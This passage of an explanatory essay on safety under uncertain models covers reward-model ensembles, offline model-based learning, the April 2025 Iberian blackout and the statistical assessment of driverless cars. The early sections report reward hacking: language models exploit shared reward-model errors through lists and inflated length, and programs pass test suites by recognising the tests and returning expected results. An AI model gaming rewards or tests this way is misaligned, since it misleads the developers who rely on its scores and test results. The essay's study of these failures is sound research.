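All three columns rise and then fall. Varied pretraining delays the fall and makes it smaller. With larger reward models, the ensembles with varied pretraining showed no fall by this measure. But the model that supplied these scores was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it evaluated, so it could share the errors that the test was meant to find. Scores from a different language model, which was not trained on those comparisons, showed more cases in which quality fell.

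### Tricks that every model liked

Eisenstein and colleagues then found that the language models had learned five behaviors that even varied pretraining did not prevent.

Assistants trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the assistants' answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest string of text they copied from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and training exaggerated both preferences. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with less information contains fewer mistakes.

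Nobody inspecting the comparisons would have predicted the lists, so they were an unmodelled failure for a developer. The longer summaries are closer to an underappreciated risk, because the preference was visible in the data but looked harmless.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it for examples far from their training data. If five models have all learned that longer responses are slightly better, they may all apply that rule to lengths that no person judged. In Rausand's terms, the comparisons the models were trained on are a coupling factor, and varying the pretraining seed does not remove it.

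### Agents that plan in a learned world

Robotics researchers found the same problem in learned models that predict how the world behaves. An agent that learns from a fixed set of records, such as driving logs, cannot try an action to see what happens. It can learn a model of the world from the records and use it to plan. But if the model wrongly predicts a good outcome for an action that isn't in the records, the agent will plan to take it.

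Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward r for taking action a in state s:

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the error in the model's prediction. They prove that if u is never smaller than the true error, and λ is set to match, the agent's expected return in the penalised model is never higher than in the real world. Nobody can compute such a u, though. They replaced it with the largest uncertainty that any of several learned models reported about its own prediction, and acknowledged that this has no guarantee.

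The substitute worked well in the paper's tests. In one, the agent had to use records of a simulated cheetah running to learn to jump. It scored about 4,000, compared with 3,000 for a similar method without the penalty and 1,800 for the best run in the records. The penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 standard tests. It more than halved the score on the other, which can happen when a penalty rules out actions that would have worked.

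*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard cutoff instead. It trains four models of the world and marks a combination of state and action as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold. An agent that reaches an unknown combination has to stop and receives a large penalty. In the paper's theory, "known" means that the model's accuracy can be guaranteed, but in the program it means only that the four models agree to within the threshold.

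Here too the substitution did little harm. The agent never did much better in the learned world than in the real one, whereas planning without the safeguard often got worse after a few hundred steps. The "real" world was itself a simulation of bodies with a few joints, but *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since applied the penalty to physical robots.

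### How a penalty can become a bonus

Even separate networks can lose their independence during training. Many methods estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. In an ensemble, each network can learn from its own estimate of the next state's value, or all can learn from one shared, pessimistic estimate. By 2022 most researchers used the shared estimate, which seems more cautious.

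Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, prove that sharing an estimate across networks can make the result optimistic. Errors pass from one state to another with weights that depend on how the network generalises, and some weights are negative. Suppose two errors have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and reach a state with weights of 1 and −0.5. With separate networks, the calculation carries the errors forward and then measures their spread, so the penalty is a standard deviation and can't be negative. With a shared estimate, it carries forward the standard deviations instead, so the penalty is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, which acts as a bonus.

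In 221 of 1,000 small random simulations, this happened for at least one combination of state and action. In larger tests, where a simulated ant had to cross mazes, methods with a shared estimate failed completely. The version with independent estimates differed by two lines of code, and its ensemble of 64 networks scored about 73 in one of the largest mazes, where the best earlier method had scored 40.

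An ensemble of 64 independent networks needs 64 times the memory of one network. Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried ensembles that save memory by having their members share most of one network, but these failed in the mazes under most settings. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a similar result for reward models, in which ensembles whose members had their own small adjustments throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in the last layer.

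### What disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much disagreement reveals about the error in the mean. Suppose J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, and use the same scale. Then

variance of the mean's error = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two add up to σ², so for errors of a given size, more of one means less of the other. With five models and σ² set to 1:

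| Correlation of errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The models' scores differ least when their mean is least reliable. Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help much. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, going from five models to an unlimited number lowers the variance of the mean's error only from 0.68 to 0.60, for the same reason that a fourth identical pump adds little.

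Suppose five reward models all give an answer 3 points. Its true quality may be 3, or it may be 1 and every model scored it 2 points too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish them. A penalty for disagreement can catch an error that one or two models make, but not one they all share. It may also reject a good answer when the models disagree but their errors cancel out.

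In one test with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they measured the errors against another learned model, and any mistake by that model looks like an error that all four share.

### Newer reward models and checkable answers

Researchers have kept improving uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives unreliable scores less weight in training and reports less reward hacking on three datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents, though in simple grid worlds. Such methods help when the reward model's uncertainty estimates are high for its unreliable scores. If developers check those estimates only on ordinary answers, they learn little about how accurate the estimates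 are for the strange answers that training may later produce.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several of these methods and concludes that the model's size and starting point matter most. It recommends starting from a model already tuned to score answers. That should make each reward model more accurate, but ensemble members that all start from the same tuned model will probably share more errors. *RewardUQ* measures accuracy and calibration, which might not reveal these shared errors.

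Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, which for some tasks can come from a simple check. Afrin and Shihab had a very small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics test problems with known solutions. The model was right only about 3% of the time, but at least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems. Selecting answers by the mean score of five reward models found a correct one for only 10%, and neither using the minimum score nor penalizing disagreement was clearly better. Comparing each answer with the known solution would have found a correct one for the full 37%.

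Developers therefore also train language models directly on checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. This removes the reward model's errors where the check is exact and covers everything that matters, but checks often fall short of that. A program's test suite, like a fault tree, lists only the failures somebody thought of. A program can pass by handling only the listed cases, or by recognising the tests and returning the expected results. Training that rewards passing will favour such programs if they are easier to find than correct ones.

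Open-ended writing may have no exact check. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families and found that the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. A developer would reach different conclusions about the same reward model depending on which judge they used as the standard.

Outside checks also need a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a guaranteed limit on how far a search can overstate quality, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs. Human judgements on that scale would cost about as much as the original comparisons, or more.

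### Stopping before the peak

Limiting the optimisation can help even if nobody has detected the error. If the language model stays close to its starting point, it produces fewer of the strange answers that all the reward models overrate. The formula for best-of-n sampling suggests that stopping at half the distance to the peak still gives three-quarters of the greatest possible improvement. If the peak came at 1,100 samples per question, for example, 11 samples would be enough for that.

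Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve quality at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. Coste and colleagues got more from combining the penalty with an ensemble, because the ensemble removed many of the errors its members did not share, and a light KL penalty was then enough for the rest.

The peak is hard to locate because the reward model's score keeps rising past it, and the members of an ensemble that share an error may not disagree any more than before. Developers have to sample the current answers and judge them in some other way. They can then add those judgements to the comparisons and retrain the reward model. For instance, new comparisons of long and short summaries would show whether people really prefer summaries that long. Coste and colleagues never updated their reward models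 during training, and they left open whether ensembles would help as much if they had.

A fixed limit on KL divergence is also a crude safeguard. It restricts real improvements as much as false ones, and Gao and colleagues point out that a small, targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while barely increasing the divergence.

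## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: a fallback built for a different failure

A limit on training reduces the harm from reward-model errors that nobody has found. Power grids have automatic fallbacks for a similar purpose, but their designers have to assume something about the failure. On 28 April 2025 the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds, and some 55 million people lost power. The main fallback, automatic load shedding, disconnected customers as designed. Engineers had built it for a shortage of power, but this collapse came from excessive voltage, and disconnecting customers raises the voltage further.

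### The rule of one failure

Grid operators plan by a rule called N-1, which requires a grid with N lines, transformers and generators in service to keep working after the loss of any one of them. Operators simulate each loss in turn and check that no line overloads and that voltages stay within limits. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, calls the rule the standard basis for designing and running a grid.

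Like the fire rule that followed Browns Ferry, this rule uses no probabilities, so it protects against an unlikely failure as well as a likely one. But it depends on a list of single failures, with no combinations. A grid with 2,000 elements has 2,000 single failures to check and about two million pairs. Leaving out the pairs is reasonable if failures are independent, because operators will usually have time to readjust the grid before the second one, but it is a mistake if the first failure makes the second likely.

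The usual checks can also miss how one disconnection leads to another. Albustami and Taha (2025) explain in *The Iberian Blackout* that standard tools calculate voltages on the main network after conditions have settled. But the relays that disconnect a power plant often measure voltage behind a transformer, and some act within a fraction of a second.

The trade publication Digital Substation reports that, by the operators' calculations, the grid met the N-1 rule throughout the morning of 28 April. Red Eléctrica says the causes of the blackout went beyond the rule. That is true of the whole sequence of events, but it is also a reason not to treat passing the N-1 check as proof of safety.

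### What reactive power does

Capacitors and the coils in motors and transformers store energy and return it twice in every cycle of alternating current. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow reactive power and measure it in MVAr, the counterpart of megawatts. It does no useful work, but it affects voltage. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. Bialek (2026) stresses in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that reactive power cannot travel far, so operators have to control voltage locally.

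A power line does both. With V for its voltage, I for its current, and a and b as constants, its net production is

aV² − bI².

A line's voltage hardly varies, so its current determines whether it produces more reactive power than it absorbs. Suppose a busy line produces 100 MVAr and absorbs 100. When the line is lightly loaded and carries half the current, it still produces 100 but absorbs only 25, and the surplus 75 MVAr raises the voltage.

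Conventional generators can absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises. Solar and wind plants can do the same with their inverters, the electronics that connect them to the grid, and Portugal and Great Britain use them this way. Spain had for many years required its plants to have this capability but had not used it, according to slides by the American research institute EPRI (2025). Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a typical setting, a 500 MW fall in output reduces the reactive power they absorb by about 100 MVAr.

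### Ninety seconds

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts, led by one from Austria and one from Hungary, to investigate the blackout. Their final report came out in March 2026.

Only ten conventional plants were controlling voltage that day, the fewest of the year, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the solar and wind plants are. Red Eléctrica had ordered another plant to start, but it did not connect in time. Shortly after noon, a fault in the controls of one renewable plant made the grid oscillate, and a slower oscillation across Europe followed. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. These measures left less current on each line, which raised the voltage, but it was still within limits at 12:32.

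ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, gives most of the times below.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW trips across five provinces |
| 12:33:18 | The voltage in the south starts to rise sharply |
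| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, still exporting, disconnects |

The three groups of trips totaled 2,010 MW, about the output of two nuclear units, and EPRI says Spain had reserves for a loss of that size. Smaller losses and extra demand in the minute before brought the shortfall to about 3,000 MW. But generating capacity was not the main problem, so a larger reserve margin of the kind PJM buys would not have addressed it. A lack of inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency, was not the main problem either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with much more inertia.

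### Why the plants tripped together

In PJM's region, cold weather made many plants fail on the same day, but those failures did not make the cold worse. In Spain, each trip raised the voltage further, which caused the next trip. When the Granada transformer tripped, the plants behind it were absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power. The grid lost that absorption, and the voltage rose at other plants.

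Albustami and Taha measure this with a ratio. Leaving out a correction for transformers, it is

K = S × Q / h,

where Q is the absorption lost in the first trip, S is how much each lost MVAr raises the voltage at a second plant, and h is the gap between the second plant's voltage and the level at which its relay acts. The second plant is at risk if K is 1 or more. Suppose S is 0.02 kilovolts (kV) per MVAr, so a trip like Granada's raises the voltage by 3.3 kV. A plant with a margin of 5 kV survives, because K is 0.66. But only 1.7 kV of margin is left, and a second trip of the same size disconnects it. Such a plant passes a test of every single loss and fails after two. With a margin of 20 kV, it could survive six.

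Spain's grid code allowed the voltage on the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV on occasion, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Spanish generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (2026). This left a margin of at most 5 kV between the highest permitted voltage and disconnection.

Many plants tripped even earlier. The voltage on the main network near Granada was 417.9 kV when the transformer there tripped, and main-network voltages in Spain stayed below 435 kV until after all three groups had tripped. One reason is that transformers adjust their ratios slowly. If a transformer is still set to raise the voltage on the plant's side by 5%, a main-network voltage 4.5% above normal becomes nearly 10% above normal at the relay. Some owners had also set their relays to act too soon. Digital Substation reports that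 at least ten trips violated the applicable requirements, although the panel could not establish the cause of most trips in the third group.

The plants that tripped included photovoltaic, wind and solar thermal plants, but this diversity gave little protection because they were all exposed to the same voltage rise and many had relays with similar settings. Most also ran at a fixed power factor, so they did nothing to counter the rise.

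The operators had reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but switched them by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

### Relays that spread the failure

An overvoltage relay protects a plant's equipment by disconnecting the plant from the grid. This is safe for the plant but can be dangerous for the grid. A similar conflict arose when driverless cars stopped in traffic during a San Francisco power cut.

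Albustami and Taha simulated the effect on test grids with many renewable plants. For each grid, they used the event that their method predicted would spread furthest.

| Test grid | Plants that tripped | Plants that reached the trip level with relays removed | Plants that tripped when renewables controlled voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 39-node grid | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| North-eastern American grid | 4 | 1 | 0 |
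| British grid | 17 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the plants that tripped would not have reached a dangerous voltage if the others had stayed connected. Owners can't just remove the relays, because the equipment needs protection. Making the relays wait 0.2 seconds before tripping cut the British cascade from 17 plants to six, but it made little difference on the other grids.

These are simplified grids in stressed conditions, not models of Spain. Albustami and Taha set up a larger test grid to resemble Iberia before the blackout. In that test, a fall in renewable output caused the same sequence of events as on 28 April, but no plant tripped when the renewable plants controlled voltage. Portugal's experience suggests the same. Conditions there were similar, but much of its renewable capacity controlled voltage, and it had no disconnections until the collapse in Spain spread there.

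### Disconnecting customers when the voltage is too high

When demand exceeds generation, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 cycles per second. This fall triggers load shedding. As the frequency drops past set thresholds, relays disconnect pumps and then blocks of customers until demand matches supply. In an ordinary shortage, this is graceful degradation, because some customers lose power so that the rest can keep it.

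On 28 April the frequency fell because high voltage was disconnecting generators. Suppose load shedding then disconnects customers who use 1,000 MW and absorb 200 MVAr of reactive power. The generation shortage shrinks by 1,000 MW, but the voltage rises because the grid loses more reactive power absorption than it did at Granada and the lines that served those customers carry less current. If the higher voltage trips another 1,500 MW of generation, the shortage ends up 500 MW larger than it was before the load shedding.

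Load shedding made the overvoltage worse in Spain. Bialek, drawing on the panel's full report, attributes this to the loss of customers who had been absorbing reactive power and to the lines becoming more lightly loaded. The panel's diagram of causes also includes the reactive power that customers and generators stopped absorbing. In Albustami and Taha's simulations, disconnecting customers started the cascade on two of the three test grids in the table.

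But load shedding did not cause the blackout. Bialek reports the investigation's finding that blocking it would not have saved the grid. The timing fits this finding. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the panel's coordinators put the point of no return at 12:33:18. Load shedding started about a second later, when high voltages were already widespread.

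The relays had worked correctly on the main network, so testing them more often would not have helped. They responded to a symptom that two different failures can produce, but their action was right for only one of those failures. A fallback meant for unforeseen failures should act only on a symptom for which its action helps, whatever the cause.

The protection on the lines to France came closer to this. It disconnects the lines when the two sides fall out of step, because staying connected would then endanger both. It does this whether the trouble began with a storm, a short circuit or high voltage, so it could work without anyone having foreseen an overvoltage blackout. In April 2025 the lines disconnected, a small area of south-west France was briefly affected, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

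A Czech power cut in July 2025 was also more limited. A fallen conductor disabled a high-voltage line, which is the kind of failure N-1 planning covers, and then a power plant disconnected. Even with this second loss, only parts of Prague and of the north of the country lost power.

### Fallbacks that fit high voltage

When a grid's voltage is too high, something must absorb reactive power quickly. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) recommends switching reactors and capacitors automatically, as France does with about half of its own. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 such devices to switch in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. Because voltage triggers the switching, the scheme can respond in the right direction whether the voltage is too high or too low.

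With automatic switching, Spain could have used the 42% of its reactor capacity that was idle, but that might not have been enough. In two of the simulated cascades, fast reactors alone could not prevent the trips, but the renewable plants' inverters could, using about 5% of their available reactive power on one grid and 3% on the other. In some British cases, preventing trips for two seconds instead of one took up to twice as much reactive power. Spain's renewable plants already had inverters, so the country had much of the equipment for a better defence but did not use it.

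Load shedding could also do less damage if the grid replaced the absorption lost when customers are disconnected. Albustami and Taha tested this for plants. When a reactor took over the absorption of each plant that tripped, the three cascades shrank from 11, 4 and 17 plants to 3, 1 and 2. Something similar might work for blocks of customers, though they did not test it.

No fallback is fast enough for every case. Across the three test grids, 60 events raised the voltage at another plant to its trip level, and fast controls could prevent the trips in only 34 of them. In one event, the voltage passed the trip level within 5 milliseconds, but the fastest control needed 20 milliseconds to start. Such cases require a margin set in advance, for example by keeping the normal voltage lower.

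### Could operators have seen it coming?

Albustami and Taha ask whether the blackout was a "black swan", a rare and hard-to-predict event, or a "gray rhino", a visible but neglected threat. They conclude that nobody could have predicted the exact sequence, but the weaknesses behind it were visible. In the terms used for the Space Shuttle, the overvoltage cascade was closer to an underappreciated risk than to an unmodelled failure.

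EPRI's review supports this. Voltages in Spain had repeatedly exceeded their limits in earlier years, and overvoltage protection had often disconnected plants and customers. At about 10:30 on the day of the blackout, high voltage disconnected some large customers, but operators did not switch to a more cautious way of running the grid. In recorded calls, they discussed the shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south and said the market's order of dispatch made it hard to get more. EPRI warns that operators can get used to violations that have done no harm before, as NASA did with its eroded O-rings. Two power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and Endesa supplied the recordings, so its emphasis on the operator should be treated with some caution. But the panel also found warning signs among the generators, some of which had repeatedly provided less voltage support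 than expected.

Better screening might have helped. On the test grid resembling Iberia, the method flagged 46 of 74 possible events as dangerous before the voltage rose, and detailed simulation confirmed 33 of them. An operator who saw so many warnings would have had good reason to add more voltage control, even without knowing which event would come first. But the method requires the voltage at each relay. On the smaller test grids, measurements from the main network alone provided too little data to reach a conclusion about 98% of the plants.

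### Responsibility and repairs

Red Eléctrica (2025) says that certain generators failed to provide the required voltage control. The power companies reply that Red Eléctrica knew about the voltage problems, according to El Món's *La CNMC sanciona a Naturgy, Iberdrola, Endesa y Repsol por el apagón*. The panel did not assign liability.

The rules make it hard to settle who is right. A conventional generator met its obligation if its reactive power was correct in nine of the 12 samples taken each hour. The samples were five minutes apart, so the entire collapse could happen between two of them. The rules set no response time and no financial penalty for falling short. Several generators were below the 75% standard that morning, but a generator could have met it and still done little in the last 20 seconds.

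In April 2026 the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, began opening proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the power companies. It said that the alleged breaches did not by themselves make any company the cause of the blackout (González, *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*, 2026). Only three cases involve "very serious" allegations (El Español, *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*, 2026). They concern both Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, as well as the operator of the Ascó and Vandellós nuclear plants. Fines for very serious breaches can reach €60 million. By early December 2026 the CNMC had calculated its first proposed fines, all for minor breaches, which carry a maximum of €600,000 (Qué!, *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón*, 2026). The CNMC expects to close about 50 cases in March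 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

Some technical repairs have moved faster. In October 2025 Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to control voltage, and further rules followed in 2026. Red Eléctrica puts the cost of its operations since the blackout at €666 million, or about four cents a day per consumer.

The panel recommends that grids across Europe keep their 400 kV networks between 380 and 420 kV, which would restore a margin of at least 15 kV in Spain. It also calls for active voltage control by generators, live monitoring of reactive power, a review of relay settings, and rules to keep small solar installations connected through brief overvoltages. For load shedding, it recommends schemes that adapt to conditions and defence plans that account for fast changes in voltage. These measures would matter outside Spain too, since another ENTSO-E panel found in April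 2026 that overvoltage had also caused a blackout in North Macedonia, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

After a total blackout, the remaining fallback is to restart the grid from plants that need no outside power. Portugal had its grid back within 12 hours and Spain within 16. The CNMC called the recovery "swift and effective", but found that nobody had ever tested the whole process and that some of the plants in the restart plans were unavailable when operators needed them. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the CNMC wants Red Eléctrica to stop these plants from scheduling maintenance for the same time, which could leave several unavailable at once.

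## Driverless cars: safe miles, cautious priors and a city-wide power cut

Testing a whole system, which nobody had done with Spain's restart plans, has an advantage over the models described so far because it doesn't require a list of failures. A car that drives a million miles on public roads can encounter hazards its engineers never thought of. But the worst failures are rare, so it takes a great many miles to learn much about them.

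### Three divided by the miles

Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, whatever happened in the other miles. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). By convention, a statistician rules out any p that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or 2.996, so the highest rate still compatible with the record is

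p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which also gave the earlier bound on unlisted reactor accidents. After 3,000 safe miles, the true rate could still be one fatal crash per 1,000 miles.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, applied this to driverless cars. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. The last column below gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without any such event to show, with 95% confidence, that it does at least as well as human drivers.

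| Event | Human drivers, per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before companies released them.

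In 2015 Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had covered 1.3 million miles. The project became Waymo, now a sister company of Google, which reported more than 100 million driverless miles in December 2025 and had expanded its fleet to more than 2,500 cars. If these cars drove day and night, like the hundred cars in Kalra and Paddock's example, they would cover 275 million miles in six months. But they carry paying passengers, so proof of their safety would come only after the release it was meant to justify.

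Over 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 190 reported crashes and 77 reported injuries, enough for a useful comparison with driverless cars, but only about one death. Driverless cars could cover that distance without a death and still have a true death rate of three per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

Software engineers had met this limit long before. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that if an assessor starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, ten years without a failure give it only an even chance of running another ten without one. Butler and Finelli made their argument about airliner software, described earlier, in the same year. Cars have a much easier target than airliners. At 25 miles an hour, the death rate with human drivers is one per 3.7 million hours, about 270 times the airliner target of one failure per billion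 hours.

### Starting from a partial belief

An assessor usually has evidence besides the road record. For example, many driverless cars have a simple monitoring system that can stop the car safely, and engineers can check this system by conventional methods. Bayes' theorem can combine such knowledge with the miles driven, but it requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. When there are few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the shape of this prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

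*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of conservative Bayesian inference to cars. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the death rate is no higher than some engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit that belief. The method works out what each would imply after the miles driven and reports the least favourable result.

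Call the goal ε, the confidence in it θ, and the rate that the assessor wants to rule out p. After n miles without a death, the least favourable prior puts a probability of θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above p. A car far more dangerous than p would probably have killed somebody already, so the hardest case to exclude is one that is only slightly too dangerous. The odds that the rate is acceptable are then

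[θ / (1 − θ)] × e^((p − ε)n).

In the paper's example, p is the human death rate and the company aims to be 100 times safer. Starting with 90% confidence in that goal gives odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the driving record has to raise the odds by a factor of 2.1. A car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while a car just above the human rate has a 47% chance. The ratio of those chances is 2.1, so 69 million miles without a death are enough.

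| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The saving over Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles therefore comes entirely from the prior belief. With 95% confidence at the start, no driving is necessary. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. This is sensible, but few such systems exist for driverless cars, and 90% confidence that an untried car is 100 times safer than a human driver is bold. Assessors can still set θ too high, although the method prevents them from accidentally adding optimism when they choose the shape of a prior.

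The method never gives confidence in a rate better than the goal, however many miles the cars drive, because the assessor stated no belief about such rates.

### After a death

A single death changes the least favourable prior considerably. The assessor also has to state the best rate any car could achieve, which is above zero because tyres will sometimes burst even on a perfect car. The paper uses 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. After a death, the least favourable prior assumes that a car which meets its goal is as good as that limit. A death would then be almost impossible for such a car, so it strongly suggests that the car being tested does not meet its goal.

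The paper's formula raises the 69 million miles in the example to about 1.56 billion. If the best achievable rate were 10⁻¹² instead, the requirement would be about 920 million miles. The requirement therefore changes by more than 600 million miles depending on a rate that assessors can only guess.

With more deaths, the method gives very pessimistic results. After 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues require 79 billion miles to support a claim that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, compared with about 5 billion under Kalra and Paddock's approach. A fleet with 43 deaths in 79 billion miles has one-twentieth of the human death rate, so requiring that many miles to claim a 20% improvement seems excessive. An assessor who has good reason to believe that even safe cars occasionally have fatal crashes can add that belief, which rules out the most extreme priors.

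A prior that is cautious for one purpose may be optimistic for another. When the aim is to rule out rates above p, the most cautious prior assumes that a bad car's rate is only just above p. An assessor who used the same prior to estimate the average number of deaths could underestimate it, because a bad car's rate might be much higher. Zhao and colleagues show that such misuse always errs towards optimism.

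Incomplete records can cause a similar error. A car's safety monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should, but some logs don't distinguish between the two. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

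### After an update

All these calculations are for a car that stays the same, but companies keep changing the software. Zhao and colleagues add a second partial belief, φ, the confidence that a new version is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim above.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles it needs |
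|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, although the assessor thinks it is probably at least as safe. The 90% confidence in the goal was for the old version and applies only partly to the new one. More driving by the old version would hardly help. With φ at 80%, even a perfect record for the old version would leave a 20% doubt about the change, so the new version would always need at least 160 million miles of its own. The same calculation applies to a move to another city.

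*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) warns against using the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human test driver takes over, to measure safety. Disengagements are common enough to count, and they fell as Waymo tested its cars. But as a car improves, its test driver may trust it more and fail to take over when necessary, which also lowers the count. A company judged by this count also has an incentive to lower it instead of improving the car, even though the count leaves out the failures its drivers miss.

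### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

A test record also contains some evidence about failures that it doesn't include. While breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before:

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 test drives went wrong. Thirty failed in one of five familiar ways, and the other ten each failed in a way that happened only once. The estimate is then 10/1,000, so the next drive has about a 1% chance of failing in a new way. This is because, if one drive is removed at random, there is a 1% chance that it is one of those ten and so failed in a way that none of the remaining 999 did.

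*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea for companies deciding when to release an AI system. A developer who checks the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks good will tend to stop on a lucky run. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. They tried it on records of AI agents writing software, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. At first, about 15% of sessions would show a new kind. Certifying that this share had fallen below 10% took about 3,000 sessions on average, and 10% is still far above the rates that matter for fatal crashes.

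The Good–Turing estimate works best when there are many rare kinds of failure, because a test turns up plenty of them exactly once. It works badly when each kind is, say, half as common as the one before. Typically only one or two kinds will have appeared exactly once, however long the test, so the estimate jumps between zero and a few times 1/n. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator avoids this problem for every pattern of frequencies. The proof uses pairs of cases that can produce identical records even though the chance of something new is 40% higher in one of them.

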